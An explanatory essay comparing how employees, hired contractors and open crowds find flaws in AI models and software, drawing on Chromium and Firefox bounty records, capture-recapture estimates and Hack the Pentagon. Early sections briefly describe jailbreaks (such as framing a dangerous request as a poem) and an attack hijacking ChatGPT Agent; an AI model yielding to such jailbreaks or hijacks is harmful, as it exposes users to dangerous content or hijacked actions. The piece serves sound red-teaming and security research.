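# Who finds which failures in AI models: insiders, contractors and open crowds compared

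## Three kinds of testers and how to compare what they find

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own people played the enemy, which during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers now use it for attempts to draw harmful, false or unauthorised behaviour out of a model before someone else does. A developer can give this work to its own staff, hire outsiders, or invite the public to try. Many do all three, so they have to decide how to split the effort. That depends on how much each group finds, how varied the findings are, and how often the groups find the same things. Much of the evidence comes from software companies, which have faced the same question for longer and have kept better records.

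### Insiders, contractors and open crowds

An insider works for the developer and can see some of the product's code, training data, internal logs or model weights (the numbers learned in training). A contractor is an outside person, firm or institute that agrees to test a specified target, usually for a fee based on time rather than results. An open crowd consists of outsiders who choose to join a contest, a public event or a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws. Most of them earn nothing unless they succeed.

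The groups differ in access and time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviews six early exercises. Crowds in these exercises worked under a time limit and could reach the model only through its programming interface. Subject experts mostly used the same interface, but they had fewer limits on time and computing power, and some received versions of the model without safety guardrails.

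Expertise is harder to rank. Employees usually know how models work, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that they may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics, and may not be free to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public. The more than 2,000 volunteers who attacked language models at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 included security consultants, doctoral students, novices and children. Pay doesn't separate the groups neatly either, because developers have compensated some consulted experts with prestige, job prospects or free use of the model instead of money.

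Some testers fit more than one group. OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give answers its developer meant it to refuse. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They are paid by result, like the rest of the crowd, but the developer selects them much as it would select contractors. Crowdworkers on an hourly wage are paid like contractors but often have no relevant training. Government institutes are even harder to classify. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute tested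 OpenAI systems with non-public access, including to variants trained to help with any request. That is close to the access an insider gets. The institute also helped to judge an open contest for attacking AI agents, Professional Security reported. Because the groups overlap, it is safer to attribute a result to a specific feature, such as deep access or payment by result, than to the tester's group.

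All three groups also use AI tools now. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) describes CodeMender, an agent Google built to improve code security automatically. Outsiders have sent bounty programmes so many AI-generated reports that one programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, temporarily suspended submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Contractors can use the same models. A count of findings therefore depends on the testers' tools and computing budget as well as the testers themselves, and older figures for "human" testers may no longer apply.

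### Software vulnerabilities and model failures

The CVE Program keeps the international catalogue of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, damaging confidentiality, integrity or availability. A typical case is a missing length check that lets an attacker overwrite memory. The same input triggers the fault repeatedly, and adding the check removes it from every updated copy.

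Many model failures happen only some of the time, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the model is safe, while one who tries it twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. Two equally skilled testers can therefore disagree about whether the flaw exists. Developers settle this by setting a threshold. For example, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) accepts a report that hidden text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time.

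There is also no agreed way to decide what counts as a single failure. If a model provides a dangerous recipe when the request is written as a poem, and again when it is written as a play, testers could call that two flaws, one flaw in how the model handles fiction, or one more sign that its training against such requests is shallow. In its rules, the CVE Program advises against counting a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. A classifier that screens prompts is imperfect detection almost by definition, so the rules would probably keep most jailbreaks out of the program's catalogue.

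Fixes differ as well. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's first bounty, opened that year, promised credit for a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change". Few jailbreaks lead to such a specific change, and OpenAI's public safety bounty still excludes them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's AI programme excludes them too, because Google says a bounty is not "the right format" for content problems. Google has also argued that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are right that fixes can be fast, but blocking one class doesn't reveal how many others exist. Retraining can also change behaviour elsewhere, so *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton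 and Gupta, 2025) calls on developers to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems.

The contrast is a matter of degree, since software patches can be incomplete too. When they are, the CVE Program leaves it to judgment whether the remaining weakness deserves a new entry. AI products also contain ordinary code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining conventional software flaws with a hijack of the model. The attack worked about half the time, according to Burges Salmon, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

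### Yield, diversity and redundancy

Three measures recur in comparisons of testers. Yield is the number of valid, distinct flaws found per unit of effort or money. Diversity is how widely the findings spread over kinds of flaw, components or harms. Redundancy is the share of findings that repeat a flaw already reported. All three depend on the rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw.

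A hypothetical test of a chatbot shows how large the effect can be. A crowd costing $6,000 submits 60 successful prompts. Of these, 45 make the chatbot insult someone and 15 produce other harms. The 60 prompts use 12 techniques, 4 for insults and 8 for other harms. The developer needs 4 fixes to stop them all, 1 for insults and 3 for other harms. A team of insiders with the same budget submits 8 prompts, which use 8 techniques and take 6 fixes to stop.

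| What counts as one flaw | Crowd's flaws | Crowd's flaws per $1,000 | Crowd's redundancy | Share of crowd's flaws about insults | Insiders' flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt | 60 | 10 | 0% | 75% | 8 |
| Each technique | 12 | 2 | 80% | 33% | 8 |
| Each fix | 4 | 0.7 | 93% | 25% | 6 |

The crowd finds more than seven times as many failures as the insiders when we count prompts, and it seems to focus heavily on insults. When we count fixes instead, the crowd finds fewer than the insiders, and its few findings look well spread. Both rows describe the same behaviour, counted differently.

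Software security has a convention for counting flaws. The CVE Program gives flaws separate entries if a supplier can fix them independently, and a single entry if it is uncertain whether the fixes are independent. Bounty panels have more discretion. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* allow the panel to treat one report as several bugs, or to give one reward for several closely related reports. Counting by independent fixes works poorly for AI models because the number of fixes depends on how the developer chooses to defend the model. Twelve techniques would count as twelve flaws if the developer blocks each phrasing separately, but perhaps as one if it trains a classifier on all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI developers grade the severity of jailbreaks by rubrics that differ between companies and that outsiders often cannot see, so even counts restricted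 to "serious" flaws may not be comparable.

Duplicate reports are useful, though each one adds to the work of triage, the checking of incoming reports for validity, novelty and severity. A duplicate shows that more than one person can find the flaw, so perhaps an attacker could too. Researchers can measure such rediscovery directly from Chrome and Firefox browser records. They can also use duplicates to estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

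### Estimating what nobody found

The method, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife biology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the higher the estimate of how many fish the lake holds.

Put invented numbers on two groups of testers. Insiders find 40 flaws in a model, a crowd finds 30, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The crowd has therefore found 12 of the insiders' 40, or 30%. If it was just as likely to find any other flaw, its own 30 findings are 30% of everything there is to find, and the total comes to

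40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct flaws, which leaves 42 that neither has seen.

This formula, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is biased in small samples, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes. Two corrected versions, the Chapman and the Webster-Kemp estimators, give about 97 and 104 for the same data. How reports are matched affects the estimate far more. If a lenient triager finds 15 matches between the two lists, the estimate drops to 80. If a strict one finds only 8, it rises to 150.

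The calculation also assumes that a flaw insiders have found is as likely as any other to be on the crowd's list. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Those flaws increase the overlap and make the search look more complete than it is. Suppose the model contains ten glaring flaws that both groups are certain to find, plus 300 obscure ones, of which insiders find 30 and the crowd 20. By chance, the groups would share about two of the obscure ones (30 × 20 / 300). The lists then hold 40 and 30 flaws with 12 in common, exactly as before, and the formula still gives a total of 100, which would leave 42 undiscovered. The model actually has 310 flaws, of which 252 are undiscovered.

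Studies of software inspections show this bias in practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several estimators on requirements documents with a known number of defects. Software professionals at a NASA centre had inspected the documents, and each inspector counted as one "capture". The typical estimate was too low. With four or more inspectors, the better methods, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of 5 to 16%. With fewer than four, no method was accurate enough to use, and a comparison of one insider team with one crowd has only two captures. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the unmet assumptions led to underestimates.

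The opposite error, an inflated estimate, occurs when the groups look for different kinds of failure. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an example from outside security, in which two methods were used to estimate the number of links between parts of a mathematical text. One method caught references by label and the other caught references by name. A writer needs only one of the two, so the lists overlapped little and the estimate was too high. A developer that sends its insiders to look for biological hazards and its crowd to look for offensive language would get an inflated estimate for the same reason. Updating the model halfway through testing causes a different problem, because the two groups then draw from different sets of flaws. Briand and colleagues could ignore that problem because all their inspectors read the same document.

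A developer that knows who reported what can get a better estimate by treating each member of the crowd as a separate capture. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods for counting species to software testing, uses an estimator called Chao2. It adds Q₁² / (2Q₂) to the number of flaws already found, where Q₁ is the number found by exactly one person and Q₂ is the number found by exactly two. If a crowd found 30 flaws, 16 reported by only one person and 4 by exactly two, the estimate is 30 + 256/8 = 62. Chao2 gives a lower bound, so at least 32 flaws remain and possibly many more, which is useful to a developer deciding whether it can stop looking.

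### Why varied testers should find more

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) gives a theoretical reason to expect a mixture of testers to find more than the same testers would by working longer. The paper sets out to explain why large programs improve so slowly under testing. If a bug has a fixed chance E of showing itself in any one test, the chance that it survives t tests is e^(−Et), which shrinks fast. But bugs differ enormously in E, so the failure rate of the whole program shrinks more slowly than it would if they were all alike. Testing removes the common bugs early and leaves rarer and rarer ones. Summed over all the bugs, the failure rate after t tests is about k/t over a wide range, where k is a constant. An earlier review of bugs in IBM's mainframe operating systems had found the same pattern.

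Since testers find bugs at the rate at which tests fail, the total found grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Doubling the number of tests always adds the same number of new bugs, k × ln 2. With k = 10, going from 1,000 tests to 2,000 finds about seven more bugs, and finding the next seven takes another 2,000 tests.

That applies to one tester who keeps testing in one way. Real testers concentrate on what they know, and Brady and colleagues show that k is proportional to the range of inputs a tester covers. The tester misses bugs outside that range. This fits their experience of software development, in which a debugging team makes rapid progress and then stalls, and a new tester who takes over the "tested" program soon finds important bugs. In the example above, if a second tester with a different range, also with k = 10, starts after the first has run 1,000 tests, she finds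 about 23 bugs between her 100th and 1,000th tests (10 × ln 10), compared with seven if the first tester runs another 1,000. Brady and colleagues add that test stages run by different people should be more efficient side by side than in sequence, because each tester then encounters bugs more often. The drawback, which they do not count, is duplicate finds where the ranges overlap.

Only part of this seems to carry over to AI models. The derivation assumes that someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found, but a fix for a jailbreak may only lower its success rate, and testers may keep finding the same failure for months. The part about coverage doesn't depend on complete fixes, so it seems safer to apply. However, it gives no reason to prefer any of the three groups, and the number of testers is a poor guide to how varied their tests are. A thousand contestants who all adapt one popular prompt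 cover little more than one of them would. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowds under time pressure kept to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, and more complex risks may have gone untested.

### What distorts the comparisons

This theory is difficult to test on real groups because insiders, contractors and crowds seldom do the same job. The most obvious difference is effort. An insider's hours appear on a payroll, while a bounty hunter who searches for three weeks and finds nothing usually leaves no record. A crowd can find many failures per dollar spent but few per hour worked. Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed what crowd exercises had cost but not what their experts had cost, so outsiders cannot calculate these two rates for many AI exercises.

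The groups also test different versions of a model. Insiders often test an early version, while the crowd gets the finished product, after the developer has fixed much of what insiders reported. If the crowd finds few failures, that may be evidence that the insiders did good work. Contractors who test a model without guardrails measure what it could do if its defences failed.

Instructions and entry rules affect what testers report. A bounty that excludes jailbreaks will record almost none, even if its participants know of many, and the wording of a task can steer volunteers towards some harms and away from others. Some outsiders have nowhere to report what they find. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. When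 a company has no channel, a low count of outside findings is poor evidence of what outsiders could find.

A clean trial would give every group the same version of the model in the same weeks, with the same scope and tools. It would log the hours of testers who found nothing, and one panel would match and grade the reports without knowing who sent them. Feffer and colleagues' questions for planning a red-teaming exercise cover much of this, including the model version, the guardrails in place, time limits, computing power, instructions and incentives. Where a full trial is too expensive, a developer can get a partial comparison from its existing records by using only flaws that were present, in scope and unfixed while both groups were looking.

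## Chrome and Firefox: employees, bounty hunters and attackers

Browser makers' records suit this comparison because employees' and outsiders' security reports are logged in the same trackers. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) collected 25,358 valid reports from 2008 to 2022 on Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of the code in Google's Chrome. Insiders filed 13,137 and outsiders filed 12,221. For Mozilla's Firefox they collected 6,066 reports from 2012 to 2022, 4,229 from insiders and 1,837 from outsiders. The data end before testers had today's AI tools. Both companies pay outsiders for reports. Google started its bounty in 2010 and still runs it. According to Google's *VRP FAQ*, the company announced its top 20 Chrome reporters of 2025 in January 2026.

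### Sorting the reports

The trackers don't reliably show who found a flaw. For Chromium, the researchers first sorted reports by the reporter's email address, counting Google's own domains and automated tools as internal. This counted some external reports as internal, because outsiders sometimes wrote to Google privately and an employee or a tool then filed the report. To find the real reporter, the researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "thanks to" and checked Google's release notes. They identified the outside reporter for 98% of external reports. For Firefox, they used bounty flags and tags, then read comments and found about 650 reports from outsiders that had seemed to come from Mozilla employees. They could tell the groups apart in 97% of cases.

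Some people had been in both groups. One Chromium reporter worked on Google's security team until 2013 and later earned bounties. Atefi and colleagues classed his reports as external, apparently including those he filed while working there.

To find rediscoveries, they followed the links from each report marked as a duplicate back to the original. They counted a rediscovery only if different people had filed the two reports, and they left out cases in which Mozilla had opened a second, more complete report of the same flaw.

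"Valid" is a broad label here, covering every original report that Google did not mark "Invalid" and every duplicate of such a report. The same five researchers had used this rule in an earlier study of Chromium alone, *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 6,130 of the 21,169 valid reports had the status "WontFix", which is supposed to mean that Google couldn't reproduce the problem, or that it was invalid, obsolete or intended behaviour. The researchers kept these reports after noticing that Google had paid bounties for ten of them. The totals for both groups are therefore better read as counts of reports than of confirmed flaws.

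### What each group reported

The two most common weaknesses are errors in handling memory. In a memory buffer error, the program reads or writes outside the space set aside for some data. In an expired pointer error, it keeps using memory after releasing it. Ordinary users run stable releases, while development releases go mostly to testers.

| | Chromium insiders | Chromium outsiders | Firefox insiders | Firefox outsiders |
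|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common weakness | Memory buffer (32.5%) | Expired pointer | Memory buffer | Memory buffer |
| Component most affected | Blink, which draws web pages | Blink | The compiler for JavaScript | The code that represents a page's structure |
| Reports on stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |

Severity differed less. Outsiders' reports were more common among critical flaws in both browsers, but the gap in Firefox must be tiny, because 25.8% of outsiders' reports there were critical, compared with 25.8% of all reports with a severity rating (1,420 of 5,513). In Chromium, 45.3% of outsiders' reports were rated high, the level below critical, compared with 50% of all rated reports.

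Atefi and colleagues used chi-squared tests to check whether insiders' and outsiders' reports could plausibly come from the same mix. In both browsers, the reports differed significantly in weakness type, component, severity, release channel and programming language. The researchers conclude that bounty programmes complement the expertise of internal teams.

### Do outsiders complement the staff?

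With this much data, even small differences can be statistically significant. For groups as large as the two in Chromium, a gap of 1.3 percentage points, say 50% against 51.3%, would pass the usual 5% threshold, so the size of the differences is more useful to know. Sivagnanam and colleagues give enough detail to calculate this for severity in stable releases, where their test compared 5,506 reports by employees and outsiders and gave a chi-squared value of 115. The square root of 115/5,506 is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Here it is about 0.14, which most statisticians would call small.

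The largest difference in the table, in release channels, is mainly due to software tools. Google's ClusterFuzz system feeds junk data to Chrome until something crashes, a method known as fuzzing, and then files the bugs automatically. The 2023 study counts these reports as internal. The 2021 study separates them from the reports employees filed by hand, and there were more automated reports (7,505) than manual ones (4,127). Around half of the automated reports concerned the newest development version. Employees' manual reports concerned stable releases more often than outsiders' reports did, at about 90% compared with 81%.

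Some differences remain after this correction. Among reports on stable releases, memory buffer errors made up 43% of employees' reports, 30% of automated reports and 22% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders also reported relatively more flaws in the user interface. These gaps are too large to attribute to sample size, and neither the tools nor the choice of release explains them. However, the labels behind them are incomplete. The weakness types come from the CVE catalogue, which had entries for only 3,166 of the 21,169 reports. About half of outsiders' reports and a fifth of employees' also lacked a severity rating, though almost every report on stable releases had one.

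Even a large difference between what bounty hunters and employees report may reflect where they looked, since bounty hunters pick their own targets and employees have assignments. Outsiders might report more interface flaws because nobody at Google was looking at the interface, in which case Google could find the same flaws by reassigning two engineers. Or they might notice things that Google's engineers miss, in which case reassigning engineers wouldn't help and Google would have a lasting reason to pay outsiders. The bounty filled a gap at the time in either case, but the trackers don't show which explanation is right.

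Neither study reports how many flaws both insiders and outsiders found. That overlap would be the most direct evidence, and it is also needed for capture-recapture. The studies do report how often anyone found a flaw again.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found more than once | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
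| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to a patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

People have little reason to report a flaw after it is patched, so the tracker usually records only rediscoveries made before the patch. The rediscovery rate therefore depends on how many people were looking and for how long, as well as on how hard the flaw was to find. In Chromium, people rediscovered flaws in stable releases twice as often as flaws in development releases. But stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters, and those reporters had more than six times as long to look. Atefi and colleagues infer that flaws in development releases are easier to find, and that testing before release removes the easy ones. This is plausible, though the number of people who reported something is a weak proxy for the number who looked. The evidence from Firefox is less clear, because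 development flaws also stayed open longer.

The same problem affects their comparison of severity levels. In Chromium, people rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate or high ones, and the researchers suggest that such flaws may be shallow. Google also took 114 days on average to patch them, three times as long as for high-severity flaws. Patching time can't fully explain this pattern, because Google patched critical flaws fastest, in 28 days, and people rediscovered those most often, perhaps because they earn the largest bounties.

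To account for patching, Atefi and colleagues also calculated the chance that someone rediscovers a still-open flaw on a given day. For Chromium, this is roughly 0.01 × t^(−0.7), where t is the number of days since the first report. The chance is about 1% on the first day and 0.1% on the thirtieth, then declines slowly for months. The curve for Firefox is much the same.

The mixture of easy and hard flaws that Brady and colleagues described would be enough to produce such a decline. In an invented example with 1,000 open flaws, each of 100 easy ones has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each day, and each of 900 hard ones has a 0.1% chance. People rediscover about 11 flaws, or 1.1%, on the first day. On the thirtieth day, they rediscover only about 0.13% of the 1,000 for the first time, because they have already rediscovered nearly all the easy ones. This is close to the Chromium curve.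 Atefi and colleagues similarly conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

Flaws can also become easier to find for a while. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, gives several reasons, including that many people use the same tools and that when someone publishes a new class of flaw, others look for more instances in popular products. In 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries within about three months. Another possible cause is hoarding, since bounty hunters might hold back a flaw in a development release until it reaches the stable one if flaws in stable releases paid more. Atefi's team checked both companies' reward rules and found no sign of higher rewards for flaws in stable releases.

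### Why the estimates of rediscovery differ

Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla, a security researcher who argued that finding and patching flaws does little good because attackers would rarely have found the same ones. Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder. He counted a rediscovery only if at least one finder had said, in public or by email, that the work was independent. Later studies had more data, and their figures varied.

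*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records for Chrome, Firefox, Android and a cryptographic library. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Its dataset contained more than 200 of them, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero Day Software Vulnerabilities Lifespan Almost Seven Years*.

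| Study | Flaws counted | Share found again | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome, high or critical | 10.8% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox, high or critical | 14.0% | Until the patch |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android, high or critical | 21.9% | Until the patch |
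| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases, any severity | 8.6% | Until the patch |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases, any severity | 9.3% | Until the patch |
| RAND | More than 200 zero-days | About 5.7% | One year |

The figures up to the patch are fairly close, and differences in counting could explain much of the spread. Ozment's is probably too low, since Microsoft may not have credited every finder. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates for both browsers. For Chrome, they had relied on the tracker's duplicate labels, which included flaws that ClusterFuzz had reported twice. Removing these and making other corrections lowered the rates by about three points. They still count flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, which is reasonable because attackers can run fuzzers too.

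Herr and colleagues' rediscovery rates for browsers may be higher than Atefi's because they left out less severe flaws. In Firefox, people rediscovered critical and high-severity flaws most often. But the bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

RAND's figure is the outlier, and the gap is wider than the table suggests. Herr and colleagues report that RAND found a rediscovery rate below 1% over 90 days or less. People rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in stable Chromium in a window that averaged 81 days. The choice of flaws probably explains the difference, which is too large to be due to time. RAND's zero-days were private discoveries that lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, according to the RAND press release that Flashpoint quotes. Flaws that last so long belong to the slow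 tail of the Chromium curve. RAND also counted a rediscovery only once it was public, so it missed attackers who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Bounty records have the opposite bias, because they cover flaws that somebody has just found and wants credit for.

A rediscovery rate of around 10% describes new flaws among people who report them, so a developer would be wrong to apply it to flaws that a skilled attacker has kept secret for years.

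The rates are also better evidence that outsiders complement staff than the differences in weakness type are. About nine in ten flaws in stable releases had only one recorded finder before the patch, so if Google had ignored an outsider's report, it would usually not have received a report of the same flaw from anyone else in the following weeks. But because the flaws were patched, nobody knows which ones employees would have found a year later. Some overlap also goes unrecorded, because an employee who has noticed a flaw has little reason to file it again once it is in the tracker. Herr and colleagues say that many organisations probably fail to log a public report as a duplicate when their own staff already knew of the flaw. In 2014, two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that much of the web relied on, within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only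 one in its records.

### Flaws that attackers used

A company wants its testers to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Atefi and colleagues therefore looked for flaws that attackers were known to have used. They started with a catalogue maintained by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and added flaws whose tracker comments mentioned exploitation. This gave them 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

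All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox the shares were 88.9% and 57.5%. The exploited flaws were also more severe. In Firefox, 62.5% of them were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. Memory buffer errors were the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers, and outsiders reported many of them. The clearest mismatch was in XPConnect, which links Firefox's JavaScript to its C++ code. Attackers exploited it more than any other component, but outsiders seldom reported flaws in it.

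Percentages based on 18 cases are imprecise. The 88.9% figure represents 16 of 18 flaws, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 99%. Reclassifying one flaw would change the figure by more than five points. For weakness type and component, the researchers couldn't statistically compare exploited flaws with outsiders' reports because too many categories were empty. They acknowledge that the results may not generalise.

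These results may depend on which flaws are counted as exploited. In an earlier study, from 2021, Sivagnanam and colleagues counted 170 exploited flaws in Chromium alone, over a shorter period. They searched the tracker for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and "zero day" and removed the false matches by hand. With that list, exploited flaws differed significantly from outsiders' reports in weakness type and programming language but not in severity. With the list of 37, they differed in severity but not in programming language. Only the difference in release channel appears in both studies, and it is almost guaranteed, since attackers have little reason to target versions that few people use.

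Both lists also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. The earlier study found that outsiders had reported 92 of the 170 exploited flaws, but some of those outsiders may have found the flaw by investigating an attack, too late to prevent it.

Atefi and colleagues recommend steering bounty hunters towards development releases and towards the types of flaw that attackers use. The case for development releases is stronger. Flaws caught before release never reach ordinary users, and the early burst of duplicates in stable releases suggests that some easily found flaws get through. Steering hunters towards the flaws that attackers use would need a longer and more consistent list of attacks. AI developers who want to aim their bounties at real misuse will have the same difficulty if they learn of only a few dozen cases.

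### What the bounties cost

Paying outsiders to find flaws can be worthwhile even when employees would have found the same flaws, if the outsiders cost less. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) examined about three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounty programmes in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Google spent roughly $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, or about $1,160 each. Mozilla spent $570,000 on 190 bounties for Firefox, or $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

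The researchers, quoted in Network Computing, put the average cost of rewards at $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox. One developer on a browser security team would cost around $500 a day, assuming a salary of $100,000 plus 50% in overheads, so each programme cost about as much as one extra employee. Press accounts turned this into a ratio, and SecurityWeek reported that bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring.

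Whether bounties cost less than hiring depends on how many flaws an employee would find. Chrome's bounty money would have paid one person $150,000 a year for just under four years. To match the bounty hunters, that person would have had to find about 130 flaws a year, compared with 50 for Firefox. Few people could find 130 a year by hand, so Chrome's bounty was probably a bargain. The Firefox comparison is closer because Mozilla paid nearly three times as much per flaw.

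But a bounty program costs more than its rewards. Employees have to read every report, including duplicates and those marked "WontFix", and the daily figures leave out this work, as well as the crowd's unpaid time. Employees also do things that bounty hunters don't, such as fixing flaws and reviewing designs. Finifter and colleagues found that most recipients had earned a single reward, and that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job. The low price per flaw therefore depends on many people being willing to search for little or nothing, and a company that hired the same people for the same hours would pay far more.

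## Hack the Pentagon and trials of hired professionals

The browser records cover bounty hunters and employees but not contractors. A well-known claim that a crowd can outdo contractors comes from the US Department of Defense, which ran the federal government's first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. Trials that gave several paid testers the same target are a better guide to what contractors find.

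### The Pentagon's first bounty

From April 18 to May 12, 2016, registered hackers could attack five public websites, including defense.gov, without risking prosecution if they kept to the rules. The bounty company HackerOne recruited them and sorted their reports. The Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) gives the main totals, and the government technology magazine FCW (2016) gives the number of people who submitted reports and the number who were paid.

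| | |
|---|---|
| Registered hackers | 1,410 |
| Hackers who submitted a report | 252 |
| Hackers who earned a bounty | 117 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid, distinct flaws | 138 |
| Total cost | $150,000 |
| Share of the cost paid as bounties | About half |

About 12% of the reports (138 of 1,189) described a valid flaw that nobody had already reported. These flaws cost an average of about $1,090 each, of which about $540 went to the hackers. Payouts ranged from $100 to $15,000, and the top earner received a fifth of the bounty money.

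The cost per flaw is close to Google's average Chrome bounty of about $1,160, but the Pentagon's flaws were probably easier to find. Two of the successful hackers, one of them 18 years old, told Federal News Network that most of the flaws were ordinary problems, such as insecure databases and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to display or run the attacker's own content.

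The other 1,051 reports were invalid or duplicates. Federal News Network says many were duplicates, but the fact sheet doesn't give the split, so the totals can't show how many flaws the crowd missed.

Like the browser figures, this cost excludes the crowd's unpaid time, including that of more than 1,100 people who registered and submitted nothing. It also excludes the work of department staff, who held daily calls during the bounty and kept a team ready to fix flaws. HackerOne's fee did cover sorting the reports. Lisa Wiswell, who led the bounty for the department, told FCW that sorting them internally would have been more trouble than the reports were worth.

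### Would a contractor have cost $1 million?

Ash Carter, the Secretary of Defense at the time, said in a statement on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center that hiring an outside firm for a security audit, "which is what we usually do", would have cost more than $1 million. The U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* repeats the figure as the department's estimate and adds that a firm might still have covered less. If a firm had found the same 138 flaws for $1 million, each would have cost about $7,250, almost seven times what the department paid.

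But no firm tested the same websites in the same weeks, and neither Carter nor the Digital Service explains how the department made its estimate. The estimate looks high for an ordinary assessment. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid professionals $2,000 each for about ten hours of penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), or about $200 an hour. At three times that rate, $1 million would buy eight working weeks of testing on each of the five websites, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The estimate is more plausible as the price of having a single firm find 138 flaws, however long that took.

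The Digital Service also says that the 138 flaws "had escaped notice from previous penetration tests". This would be stronger evidence if the agency said who ran those tests, when, and how many flaws they found. Any newly discovered flaw has escaped earlier testers, unless it was introduced after they left. Brady and colleagues described new testers quickly finding bugs in programs that others had supposedly finished testing, so a contractor who arrived after the crowd might well have found flaws that the 1,410 hackers had missed.

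The Christian Science Monitor's *The technologist convincing the Pentagon to love hackers* comes closest to reporting a contractor's actual results. The department had paid one vendor $5 million over three years, and the vendor had found fewer than ten vulnerabilities, which works out to more than $500,000 per flaw. This figure can't be compared with the bounty's $1,090 per flaw, because the article doesn't say what the vendor was testing or whether it had other duties, and any tester would find few flaws in a secure system.

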